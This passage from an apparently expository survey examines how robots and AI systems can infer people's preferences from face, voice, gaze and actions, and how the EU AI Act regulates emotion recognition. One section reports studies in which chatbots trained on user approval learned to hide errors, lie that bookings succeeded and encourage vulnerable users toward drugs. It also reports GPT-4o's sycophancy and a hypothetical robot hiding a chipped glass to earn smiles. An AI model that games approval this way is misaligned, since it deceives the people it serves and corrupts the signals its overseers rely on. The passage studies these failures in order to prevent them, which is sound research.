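The latest challenge uses only the face. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) provided webcam videos of 45 people watching clips, most of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. The organisers' network had to tell from the viewer's face whether the clip contained a failure. Its macro-F1 was 0.50, compared with 0.46 for always answering "failure". In a second task, 29 people watched clips that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether it would be good or bad. Given one viewer who expected a good outcome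 and one who expected a bad one, a second network correctly identified which was which 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

These baselines are simple, and a few teams beat them in each of the two later challenges, but the organisers' papers don't give the winning scores. The papers also don't compare the channels one by one, so we can't tell from the challenges whether adding voice or posture to the face helps. Still, if a new person's face and voice are such weak evidence of an obvious robot mistake, they are unlikely to be strong evidence of how that person would trade minutes against chipped glasses.

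The best channel also depends on what a system needs to predict. *Sympathy Begins with a Smile, Intelligence Begins with a Word* (Novikova, Dondrup and colleagues, 2017) compared how people behaved while talking to a robot with how they later rated it. Facial expressions and prosody were the better predictors of how likeable the robot seemed, while features of the dialogue, such as the number of turns, more often predicted how intelligent it seemed. A designer who keeps a camera because it helps predict likeability might find that it adds little to learning how the owner wants the table cleared.

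### The studies side by side

The table adds the driving study by Abi Nader and colleagues, which had the clearest gain from combining signals among the studies with real people. "Best single source" is the best result the researchers reported without combining the signals in the second column. Higher is better for accuracy and F1, and lower is better for errors and conflicts.

| Study | Signals | People | Target | Best single source | Combination | Main weakness |
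|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, Candon and colleagues | Questionnaire; face, head and gaze | 194 | Preferred helper | F1 0.52 (questionnaire) | F1 0.56 | Best of many versions, with no separate test group |
| Chatbot answers, Chang and colleagues | Mouse; webcam gaze | 59 | Better of two answers | 62.7% (mouse) | 64.2% | Test answers helped to select the measurements |
| Pizza, Candon and colleagues | Own actions; buttons | 21 | Working preferences | Error 0.91, conflicts 33% (own actions) | Error 0.85, conflicts 36% | No significant overall difference |
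| Driving, Abi Nader and colleagues | Steering; words | 15 | Driving style | Error 0.57 (words) | Error 0.46 | People taught a style they had been given |
| Robot coach, Spitale and colleagues | Face, voice and posture | 23 | Robot's mistakes | Not reported | F1 0.54 | Close to chance |
| Robot conversation, Cao and colleagues | Face, head and speech | 42 | Robot's mistakes | Not reported | F1 0.24 | Many false alarms |

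## What should a system do when a channel is unreliable or channels disagree?

Low scores like those in the ERR@HRI challenges can occur because the camera misses a reaction, the person is reacting to something else, or the person expresses themselves differently from the people in the training data. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a designer has to find out which applies before deciding how much weight to give a channel.

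### Three kinds of failure

| Failure | Example at the dinner table | How to detect it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor misreads the behaviour | The software takes a shadow for lowered brows | Compare its output with trained human coders | A better camera or program |
| The behaviour doesn't track the preference | The owner scowls while trying to remember a recipe | Compare the behaviour with the owner's explicit answers | Less weight, or more information about the context |
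| The relation between them changes | The owner smiles at a clatter because guests are present | Repeat the comparison with other people and in other situations | A new calibration |

Software that codes action units (facial muscle movements) shows how large sensor errors can be. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best programs agreed with human coders about 90 per cent of the time on well-lit, posed faces from a new collection. In a 2017 contest, 38 programs coded everyday pictures with accuracy below 83 per cent and F1 below 0.65. Programs have probably improved since then.

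Better software for detecting facial movements can only partly fix an unreliable face channel. Suppose a robot's owner lowers their brows in 40 per cent of the moments when the robot displeases them and in 10 per cent of other moments. Lowered brows are then four times as likely when the robot displeases them. If the software detects 80 per cent of the real movements, but also reports a movement in 10 per cent of the moments when the brows are still, its reports are only 2.2 times as likely when the robot displeases them. Perfect software would raise that ratio to four but no higher, because the owner also lowers their brows for other reasons.

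### The dispute over faces

Psychologists disagree about how much faces reveal, even when a camera records them perfectly. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a facial expression that appears often when people feel the emotion (*reliability*) and rarely when they don't (*specificity*). They also asked whether the pattern holds across studies and cultures, and whether there is independent evidence that people felt the emotion. They counted reliability and specificity rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong support, 40 to 69 as moderate and 20 to 39 as weak.

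The largest analysis the reviewers cite pooled 76 studies with 4,487 people. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. The intensity of the expression correlated with measures of the emotion at 0.31 on average. In a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight gave the kind of smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with somebody. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* quotes the reviewers' conclusion that "it is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile".

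How much a robot could learn from a scowl depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry, as well as when they are. If people scowl in 22 per cent of angry moments and 2 per cent of other moments, a scowl raises the odds of anger elevenfold. If they scowl just as often when they aren't angry, a scowl is no evidence of anger. Barrett and colleagues could not give an average for specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make the expression without the emotion. Even in the first case, the absence of a scowl would lower the odds of anger by only about a fifth, so a calm face is weak evidence that all is well.

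The most extensive evidence on the other side comes from Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and asked the viewers which of 34 emotions they felt. One viewer's recording predicted the average feelings about a video in that viewer's country with a correlation of only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Averaging many viewers' facial reactions raised the correlations to 0.70 and 0.80 respectively, after a correction for the limited number of viewers.

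The two groups are closer on single faces than the dispute suggests, since both reject the idea that each emotion has one diagnostic expression. They disagree mainly about why faces vary. Barrett and colleagues argue that the meaning of a facial movement depends heavily on the situation and the culture. Cowen and colleagues think that the meaning is largely shared, and that cultures differ mostly in how intensely people show emotion.

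They tested this by training a model on American faces and applying it to Japanese ones. At first it failed, with a correlation of 0.01. They then *normalised* the measurements within each country by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they trained on Japanese faces and applied the model to American ones, normalising raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.61. This is good evidence that intensity explains much of the difference between these two samples. However, the study had only 61 Japanese participants, and the researchers told everybody to react expressively, in a way that would let others understand their feelings. Several of the researchers worked for Google or for Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring expressions.

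Professional actors' expressions vary too. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. But *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) points out that researchers often confuse three questions: what people's faces do when they feel something, how accurately others infer the feeling, and how others respond to the look of a face whatever the person feels. Reading an owner's reactions depends on the first question, which posed photographs can't answer.

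### Predicting a preference without naming an emotion

A robot clearing the table can learn directly which facial movements occur when it does something its owner dislikes, without deciding whether the owner is angry. EMPATHIC did this with gains and losses of money. This approach avoids one difficulty in the dispute. Barrett and colleagues stress that no objective measure identifies an emotion, so researchers have to rely on people's reports or their own judgment. A preference is easier to check, because the robot can ask the owner to choose between two ways of working and see whether the choice matches what it inferred from the owner's face.

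Differences between people also do less harm. If one owner presses their lips together whenever glasses touch and nobody else does, the movement is useless as a general sign of anger but very useful for reading that owner. In the data from Cowen and colleagues, about 70 per cent of the information in people's faces about their own reported feelings was not shared with other viewers of the same videos. The face therefore carries some information about individual taste, though the total is modest.

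The same expression can still have different causes. An owner who scowls in concentration will mislead the robot whether it stores the scowl as "anger" or as "dislikes stacking". The robot also can't average over hundreds of viewers, only over one owner's reactions to many similar events. This reduces momentary noise but doesn't correct for that person's lasting habits, so the robot has to calibrate each channel for each person.

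### Estimating β from a few answers

A robot could keep one β each for its owner's voice, face and demonstrations, with a separate set for everybody else in the house, and estimate each β from explicit answers.

For the voice, suppose the robot asks the owner about 20 events, and the owner disliked ten and was content with the other ten. A program has separately classified the owner's tone during each event as pleased or displeased, and it matches the answer in 16 cases. The estimated accuracy p is then 80 per cent. If Δ is the difference in reward between a good event and a bad one, the Boltzmann rule gives

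β = log[p / (1 − p)] / Δ

With Δ = 1, β is log 4, or about 1.4. The robot should count mistakes on good and bad events separately, because if the owner had been pleased with 16 of the 20 events, a program that always answered "pleased" would also have matched 16 times.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of β, because the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 58 and 92 per cent. After four matches out of five, the range would be 38 to 96 per cent, which is too wide to show whether the voice was better than a coin toss.

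The robot can do better by starting with what researchers know about other speakers. If the voice is right about 60 per cent of the time for most people, the robot can begin as though it had already seen six matches and four mismatches from its owner. After four real matches out of five, its estimate is (6 + 4)/(10 + 5), or 67 per cent. The estimate is 73 per cent after 16 matches out of 20 and 78 per cent after 80 out of 100, as the owner's data gradually outweigh the starting assumption. Starting too low is also safer than starting too high, as Ghosal and colleagues found and the pizza simulations confirmed. *MAVRL* suggests inferring such parameters along with the reward, although its experiments set each β in advance.

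### Is the owner indifferent or just inexpressive?

A flat voice may come from somebody who doesn't care about the glasses or from somebody who cares a lot but seldom shows it. If w is how much the owner minds an event and b is again how strongly their voice reflects this, the expected change in the voice is

change = b × w

As with β and the reward in choices, only the product of b and w matters. A b of 0.2 with a w of 5 gives the same change as a b of 1 with a w of 1, so the robot can't separate them by recording the same event repeatedly. Dividing each person's reactions by their own standard deviation makes a quiet person's reactions comparable with a loud person's, but it also hides any real difference in how much the two people care.

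To resolve the ambiguity, the robot might ask how many extra minutes the owner would accept to keep the glasses apart. The answer measures w without relying on tone of voice. The owner's reactions to other events also help. An owner who sounds flat when glasses touch but lively when the robot blocks the television is probably not inexpressive, and may not mind the glasses touching.

For some purposes the robot doesn't need to know b. If the owner's voice rises by 0.6 units when two glasses touch and by 0.2 units for each minute of delay, the robot can divide the first number by the second. This cancels b and implies that the owner minds a touch about as much as a three-minute delay. The calculation assumes that b is the same for both kinds of event, which may be wrong for people who complain freely about delays but think it rude to complain about glasses. In the study by Cowen and colleagues,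 expressions of joy and disgust were over 60 per cent stronger in North America and Europe than in Japan, while a few other expressions were slightly stronger in Japan. A single setting for each person's expressiveness may therefore be too simple.

Inexpressive people also take longer to learn from. If someone's reactions are a tenth as large as usual and the noise is the same, the robot needs about a hundred times as many recordings to reach the same relative precision.

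### When the most heavily weighted channel is wrong

*MAVRL* tested whether using several channels protects a system from a fault in any one of them. It used simulated feedback and made one kind at a time much noisier than the model assumed. For comparisons, the simulated person had a β of 0.01, which made the answers almost random, while the model assumed 5. For demonstrations, the real value was 0.1 and the assumed value was 10. Other tests added noise to the ratings or made the simulated person much less inclined to stop the agent than the model assumed.

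The table gives the share of its normal score that each model kept on two of the grid worlds:

| Corrupted feedback | That kind alone, cliff grid | All four kinds, cliff grid | That kind alone, sparse grid | All four kinds, sparse grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% | 90% | 25% | 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% | 38% | 10% | 50% |
| Ratings | 72% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| Stops | 35% | 100% | 22% | 90% |
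| All four | – | 43% | – | 50% |

The combination did very well when the comparisons, ratings or stops were faulty, but faulty demonstrations did about as much damage as corrupting everything at once. The exact percentages are uncertain because each condition had ten runs. The standard errors on the sparse grid are consistent with each run either succeeding or failing completely, in which case 50 per cent means that five of the ten runs succeeded.

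The assumed β probably explains much of the damage. At a β of 10, the model treats an action 1 point worse than the best one as 22,000 times less likely. The simulated demonstrator, with a β of 0.1, would choose the best action only 1.1 times as often as the worse one. So the model treated careless moves as nearly certain evidence about the reward. Random comparisons also tend to contradict each other. The model had only one demonstration, so no other could contradict it, and it could count for as much as all 64 comparisons.

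Redundancy therefore gives little protection against an error in the channel the estimate relies on most, which may not be the channel that works best alone. On the cliff grid, stops scored highest alone, yet corrupting them did not lower the combined score. On a third grid, comparisons scored highest alone, but the combination kept 96 per cent of its score when the comparisons were faulty and 77 per cent when the demonstrations were. To find which channel the estimate relies on most, a designer has to corrupt each channel of the combined system in turn.

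One safeguard is to allow for the possibility that a signal tells the robot nothing. If the robot assumes a 10 per cent chance that a demonstration is uninformative, its observation model becomes

P(x | r) = 0.9 × P_normal(x | r) + 0.1 × P_random(x)

If only two demonstrations are possible, and the one the robot sees is almost certain under the first reward and almost impossible under the second, the normal model might give odds of thousands to one for the first reward. The new model gives at most 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, so a few clear answers from the owner could still outweigh the demonstration. The allowance for error should apply to the demonstration as a whole, because an owner with a sore wrist will carry every glass one at a time, and a robot that treated each trip as a separate chance of error would soon be certain again.

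### Four ways to handle a disagreement

As the robot carries all the glasses in one armful, its owner says "that's fine" in a tense voice. Imagine that the robot knows from earlier evenings how often each combination occurs:

| What the owner does | If they value speed | If they value care |
|---|---|---|
| Approves in a relaxed voice | 70% | 5% |
| Approves in a tense voice | 5% | 20% |
| Complains in a relaxed voice | 5% | 45% |
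| Complains in a tense voice | 20% | 30% |

Starting from even odds, spoken approval alone gives a 75 per cent chance that the owner values speed, and a tense voice alone gives 33 per cent. Averaging the two gives 54 per cent, which discards most of what the robot knows. Trusting only the more reliable channel, the words, gives 75 per cent. Multiplying the likelihoods as though the channels were independent gives 60 per cent.

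All three calculations favour speed, but the table shows that this combination is four times as common among owners who value care. *Treating the conflict as information* therefore gives only a 20 per cent chance that the owner values speed. The tense approval may be politeness, and other conflicts may be sarcasm. This method needs enough examples of each combination, and the robot may have seen a polite but tense approval only once or twice.

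Two channels can also conflict because the owner has mixed feelings. The owner may be pleased that the table is nearly clear and annoyed by the noise. Both readings are then correct but are about different things, and a robot that assumes only one is correct will discard a real preference. Cowen and colleagues found that many of their videos evoked blends of emotions, such as amusement with joy or anger with fear.

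For numerical estimates, the robot can check whether a disagreement is too large to be noise. In the earlier example, it estimated how much the owner minded touching glasses from the voice and the face, with error variances of 1 and 4. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4), or 2.2. Readings of 2 and 9 are more than three standard deviations apart, which should happen in fewer than one in 500 pairs of readings. Inverse-variance weighting would still combine them into 3.4 and report the usual variance of 0.8. A cautious system would instead treat the gap as evidence that a sensor has failed or that the two channels are measuring different things.

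Recent language models that accept sound and video also need a way to choose between channels. *Learning What to Attend First* (Rha, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) found that one such model usually began explaining a person's emotion by describing what was visible, because its training examples began that way. If that description was wrong or irrelevant, the rest of the explanation tended to build on it, even when the tone of voice was the better clue.

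To correct this, they tested the model on each training clip with sound alone, with video alone and with both. If it named the right emotion only from the sound, they labelled sound as the dominant channel for that clip. They then trained the model to start its explanation with the dominant channel and rewarded it when the explanation supported the right emotion. On the DFEW collection of clips, the model gave the right answer with an emotionally inconsistent explanation in 7.37 per cent of cases, down from 18.10 per cent.

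This method can trust whichever channel is more reliable in each clip. But identifying the dominant channel requires the correct answer, so the model has to predict which channel is dominant in new clips. The percentages measure whether the explanations fit the answers across the whole collection, including clips where face and voice agree, so they are weak evidence of how well the model resolves conflicts. Choosing one channel would also miss the meaning of sarcasm or polite approval.

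### When to ask

The remaining option is to *ask the person*, which is worthwhile if the robot's confidence p in its best guess is low enough that

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of the question

If a robot is 60 per cent sure what its owner wants, and a mistake would annoy the owner as much as a five-minute delay, guessing is as bad on average as a two-minute delay. Answering a question takes the owner half a minute, so the robot should ask. Above 90 per cent, it should go ahead without asking. This assumes that the owner answers truthfully, but an owner who says "that's fine" to be polite may do so again when asked. A choice between two specific plans may be easier to answer honestly than "was that all right?".

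Each answer also helps calibrate the channels, but a robot that asked only when the channels disagreed would learn the wrong weights. If the voice is right 80 per cent of the time and the face 70 per cent, with independent errors and two possible answers, they disagree in 38 per cent of cases. In those cases, the voice is right 63 per cent of the time and the face 37 per cent, so the robot would conclude that the face was worse than guessing. To avoid this, it should also ask at randomly chosen moments.

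### The same answers, read and heard

The explicit answers used for calibration can depend on how people receive the options. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts, each with two possible replies, from a collection of chatbot conversations. They randomly assigned people to read the replies or hear them in a synthetic voice. The 94 participants who passed an attention check each rated the replies to 20 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100, giving each reply about nine ratings in each medium.

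The readers and the listeners preferred the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Noise explains part of the disagreement. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers, where 1 means another group would give the same ratings apart from a constant shift. If the difference between two replies' ratings were as reliable as the ratings themselves, two groups with the same tastes would pick the same winner about 78 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower because many pairs were close. Agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only pairs with a clear winner.

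The medium seems to have changed some judgments. For 40 prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, the winner changed in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for the others. If the two groups' preferences were unrelated, the winner would change in about half of cases. In their written reasons, listeners more often used words such as "user" and "help", and readers "detail" and "response". Both groups rated longer replies higher, but the effect was about 40 per cent larger for readers.

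Readers and listeners also used the scale differently. Readers rated the reply they chose an average of 42 points above the other (median 34), while listeners rated theirs 28 points above (median 20). A system that treated any gap below 30 as a tie would therefore ignore more than half of the listeners' preferences but fewer than half of the readers'. A more expressive synthetic voice appeared to close about 61 per cent of the difference between readers' and listeners' gaps, but the result wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

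The experiment varied how people received the replies, but everybody answered with the same slider, so it doesn't compare tone of voice with other ways of expressing a preference. The result still matters for a robot that asks its owner to choose between two plans, because the owner might choose differently after hearing the plans than after reading them. The robot could avoid some of this by showing the actual behaviour, but that takes longer.

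### How to test reliability across channels

Broukhim and colleagues measured how far raters agree with each other. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.31 for listeners and 0.24 for readers. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which is how nine or so ratings reach about 0.8. But this measure counts differences of taste between people as error. A household robot needs to know how consistently *one* person reacts, so a proper test would expose the same people to the same events on several days. If an owner's vocal reactions to the same event have a reliability of 0.3 from one day to another, the formula gives 0.79 for the average of nine.

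Someone may scowl at every recipe, so a consistent signal isn't enough to infer what they prefer. Researchers would also have to record what people want by asking them to make explicit choices at random moments, with something real to gain or lose. For each person and channel, they could then measure how often the signal appears when the robot goes against the person's preference and how often it appears otherwise. Human coders would check a sample of the recordings to distinguish software errors from the person's habits.

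Researchers should record all the channels at the same time and hold some sessions with guests or under time pressure. They should also keep some days and some people out of the calibration data. They could use this held-out data to compare averaging the channels, trusting one channel, modelling the conflict and asking the person, and to check whether the system is right about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence.

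Such a test would need about 64 events for each person in each situation to measure an accuracy near 80 per cent to within 10 percentage points. With four situations, that is 256 events per person, each with an explicit answer. Researchers might have to study a few households in this detail and use shorter sessions with many more people to find out how much the results vary.

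## What happens when a system is trained to produce the reactions it reads?

A designer could reward the robot directly for its owner's smiles, warm tones of voice or attentive looks, instead of having it use these reactions to learn what the owner wants. Such a robot may well serve its owner better, since people often smile when a job goes well. But the robot can also get smiles by flattering its owner, playing a favourite song or withholding bad news, and training on smiles rewards these as much as doing the job well.

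### A chipped glass

Suppose the robot chips a glass on 10 evenings out of 100, and at first always reports the damage. The owner smiles on 80 per cent of the evenings without damage and 10 per cent of those with damage. That makes 72 smiles on evenings without damage and 1 on an evening with it, so after a smile the probability that the glasses are intact is almost 99 per cent.

Now suppose the robot sometimes puts the chipped glass at the back of the cupboard and says nothing. The owner, unaware of the chip, smiles 80 per cent of the time, as on any good evening. A program that maximises smiles will therefore learn to hide the glass every time. Smiles rise from 73 to 80 per 100 evenings, but only 72 of those 80, or 90 per cent, fall on good evenings. Since the glasses were intact on 90 per cent of all evenings, a smile no longer gives any evidence about them.

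The owner's preferences and facial habits haven't changed. Smiles used to indicate intact glasses because the owner knew whether they had broken, but the robot has learned to control what the owner knows. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. A signal's accuracy on old recordings can't show whether it would stay accurate as a training target.

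The owner might judge the robot's options quite differently after learning all the facts:

| What the robot does after chipping a glass | Chance of a smile that evening | Owner's later rating, knowing everything (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports it | 10% | 7 |
| Hides it | 80% | 1 |
| Hides it and plays the owner's favourite song | 90% | 0 |

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) distinguishes *revealed preferences*, which people show by what they choose, from *ideal preferences*, which they would have if they were rational and informed. The last column is closer to an ideal preference, and the smile is at best a revealed one.

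Optimising an imperfect signal doesn't always end this badly. Suppose there are 100 ways to clear the table, and the owner's reaction to each is its real value plus an unrelated part of equal variance, such as how funny the robot looks. If the robot picks the way with the best reaction, that reaction will be about 3.5 standard deviations of real value above average, and on average half of that will be real. The robot overestimates its success but still does well. The danger is actions that improve the reaction by making the result worse, and a longer search is more likely to find one.

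### Evidence from thumbs-up buttons

Some experiments described earlier come close to rewarding a system for involuntary reactions. Veeriah and colleagues' agent responded to posed faces, but its rewards came from a button. Cui and colleagues' taxi used faces only to learn which objects to pursue, so it gained nothing by amusing the viewer.

Chang and colleagues went furthest by training language models on preferences predicted from readers' mouse and eye movements. But the answers were ones people had already read, so the models couldn't try out new ways of holding a reader's attention. The predictor had learned that people tend to prefer the answer they read further into. Over many rounds with new readers, a model trained on that signal might learn to put the useful part at the end.

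The closest case with repeated training uses explicit user feedback, which is only analogous to frowns and glances. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct to win approval from users played by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the chatbot to make answers with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

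In one task, a chatbot tried to make a booking and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users who heard about the error tended to give negative feedback, so the chatbot learned to hide it. It would say that the booking had succeeded, question whether the user should travel at all, or carry on as if nothing had happened.

In another task, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged those users and gave everybody else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were the same as before training. A household robot would be well placed to single people out in this way, because it can identify the person whose reactions it is trying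 to improve. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid annotator, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses.

The researchers designed the simulated users so that harmful answers could earn approval. The study therefore doesn't show how often real people would reward such answers, but it is good evidence that models learn to give them through ordinary training when they earn approval. Problematic behaviour also increased in other models of up to 27 billion parameters.

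OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that led GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

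Immediate approval misled OpenAI twice, first as a training reward and then as a release test. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company released it although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. We can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

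Involuntary reactions could be easier to exploit than ratings, because someone who notices flattery can withhold a thumbs up but may smile anyway. They could also be harder to exploit, because noisy readings slow training down. If one action gets a smile 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, it takes about 200 trials of each to separate them by two standard errors. If the software misreads a quarter of the faces, it takes about 800. A single household robot would need a long time to collect that many, but a company could do it much faster by pooling data from thousands of homes.

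### Do several channels make gaming harder?

It seems harder for a robot to get misleadingly good reactions from a person's voice, face, gaze and actions all at once than from just one of them. Suppose each channel still looks good 30 per cent of the time after bad work, independently of the others, and the robot is rewarded only if all four look good. Bad work would then be rewarded 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent, of the time.

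Hiding the glass defeats this safeguard because it changes what the owner believes. An owner who doesn't know about the damage sounds content, looks content, has no reason to stare at the cupboard and goes on handling the glasses as before. If c is the probability that one manipulation moves every channel, the probability of an undeserved reward with n channels is

c + (1 − c) × 0.3ⁿ

With c = 0.2, this is 44 per cent for one channel and 21 per cent for four. Even a hundred channels can't bring it below 20 per cent. Training also tends to raise c, because it reinforces whatever works, and a trick that moves all the channels at once works best. So the channels' errors may not be independent after training, even if they were in the original recordings.

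The way the channels are combined also affects which behaviour is rewarded. If the reward is the sum of four scores, a song that raises the face score by 0.9 and lowers the voice score by 0.2 beats honest work that raises each score by 0.1. Using the lowest score instead would favour the honest work, but this rule is strict. If each channel independently looks good 80 per cent of the time after good work, all four do so only 41 per cent of the time.

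Both studies of user feedback give reasons to doubt that extra signals are enough. OpenAI believes that its changes, including the new reward, weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Williams and colleagues used a language model as a second judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some tasks, but in the booking task it stopped the chatbot from lying only for the chatbot to learn to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

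A more useful addition to voice and face would be a signal that doesn't depend on the owner's impressions, such as a count of intact glasses from a camera the robot can't control. But someone would have to think of counting glasses, and reading reactions was partly meant to avoid that kind of specification.

### Delayed judgements, confirmation and limits

*Delayed judgement* means asking the owner for a rating a week later, when they may have found the chipped glass. Suppose they give 9 if they found nothing wrong, 7 if the robot reported a chip and 1 if they discovered a hidden one. If they find hidden chips with probability q, hiding a chip earns 9 − 8q on average. Reporting it earns more only if q is above one quarter, so a delayed rating can still reward concealment when damage is hard to find.

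Waiting longer raises q, but by then the robot has done hundreds of other things, so it is harder to tell which of them the rating reflects. A robot that plans over longer periods also has more time to influence the judgment. Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve. People may also adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances, as Li notes, so an owner might eventually stop minding chipped glasses.

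With *explicit confirmation*, the robot asks the user for a considered answer. It could show its owner the chipped glass and ask whether they want to hear about such damage right away. This takes the owner's time, and it works only if the owner has the facts. The simulated users in the booking task explicitly approved a false claim. The designer should probably set the wording of these questions in advance, because a robot that chose its own wording might learn to ask leading questions.

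*Limits on optimisation* keep the robot close to behaviour that people have already checked. Let π₀(a) be the probability that a trusted robot takes action a. If a penalty of λ times the divergence from π₀ offsets the reward for smiles, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(smile(a) / λ)

where smile(a) is the chance of a smile. Suppose the trusted robot hides a chipped glass 5 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, the trained robot hides it 10 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.25 this rises to 46 per cent, and with λ = 0.1 to 98 per cent. A large λ is therefore safer, but it holds back a real improvement just as much if that improvement earns the same extra smiles. Williams and colleagues tried a different restraint, mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, harmful behaviour hardly fell, while scores on safety tests improved.

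The robot can also leave smiles out of its reward and treat them only as evidence about the reward function r. Its observation model then has to include what the owner knows. An owner who hasn't seen the chip is equally likely to smile whether or not they mind chips, so the smile doesn't change the robot's beliefs and hiding the glass doesn't benefit the robot. Modeling other people's knowledge correctly is difficult, and a robot that wrongly assumed its owner had seen the chip would conclude from the smile that they didn't mind.

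### Consent to involuntary signals

People can choose not to answer a question more easily than they can suppress a wince. If a guest says they are enjoying the evening but keeps glancing at the clock, a robot that reads gaze learns something the guest chose not to say. The robot might also reveal it to others by fetching the guest's coat.

Agreeing to let a robot clear the table doesn't mean agreeing to let it read people's reactions. A proper request for consent would explain which signals the robot reads, what it infers, who can see the result and how long it keeps the data. The owner can't consent on behalf of guests, whom the camera also records. Deleting the recordings straight after use would help, although what the robot infers from them, such as a guest's boredom with the host, may be more private than the video.

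People who know that a system reads their reactions may also react differently. In the earlier example, the owner lowered their brows in 40 per cent of the moments when the robot displeased them and in 10 per cent of other moments. If the owner discovers that frowning makes the robot hurry, and starts to frown in 30 per cent of those other moments, the ratio of the two rates falls from 4 to 1.3. Hiding annoyance would also lower the ratio. In either case, the robot has to recalibrate.

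This is also a problem for training data. Cui and colleagues' viewers didn't know how their reactions would be used, so a network trained on their faces may not work well for owners who know what the camera is for. Keeping owners uninformed would make the data more natural, but they couldn't meaningfully consent, and European law restricts the practice.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates *emotion recognition systems*, which it defines as systems for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "biometric data" to include facial expressions, voice, typing rhythm and eye tracking, alone or in combination, even if the data don't identify anybody.

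Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The article mentions only emotions, but the European Commission interprets it to cover intentions too. "Workplace" also covers recruitment and mobile work sites, so the ban could apply in a home where a cleaner or carer is working. There is no exception for workers who consent. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

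The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Medical reasons include therapy with certified medical devices but not general monitoring of stress or well-being. Safety means protecting life and health, not property. A warehouse robot might therefore be allowed to detect that a worker is alarmed to avoid injuring someone, but not to avoid damaging goods.

Emotion recognition outside work and education is generally legal but counts as high-risk, which brings further duties. It may still be illegal if it meets the conditions of the Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation, which could matter for a system trained to produce reactions. The main dates are as follows:

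| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people, Article 50(3) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for other emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

The first date comes from *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and the last comes from Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The amendment did not postpone the duty to inform.

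Under that duty, deployers must tell people exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating and follow data protection law. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes an exception for systems that detect, prevent or investigate crimes, subject to safeguards. Under the Act, people who use a system privately aren't deployers, so a hotel would have to inform its guests but a homeowner would not. The European Commission approved guidance on this duty on 20 July 2026. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidance applies only after formal adoption in all EU languages, but the duty doesn't depend on that adoption.

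Preference inference falls clearly on one side or the other in some cases:

| System | Position under the Act and guidelines |
|---|---|
| A factory robot infers from a worker's voice that they are annoyed | Banned, unless for medical or safety reasons |
| A school's software infers from faces whether students are interested | Banned |
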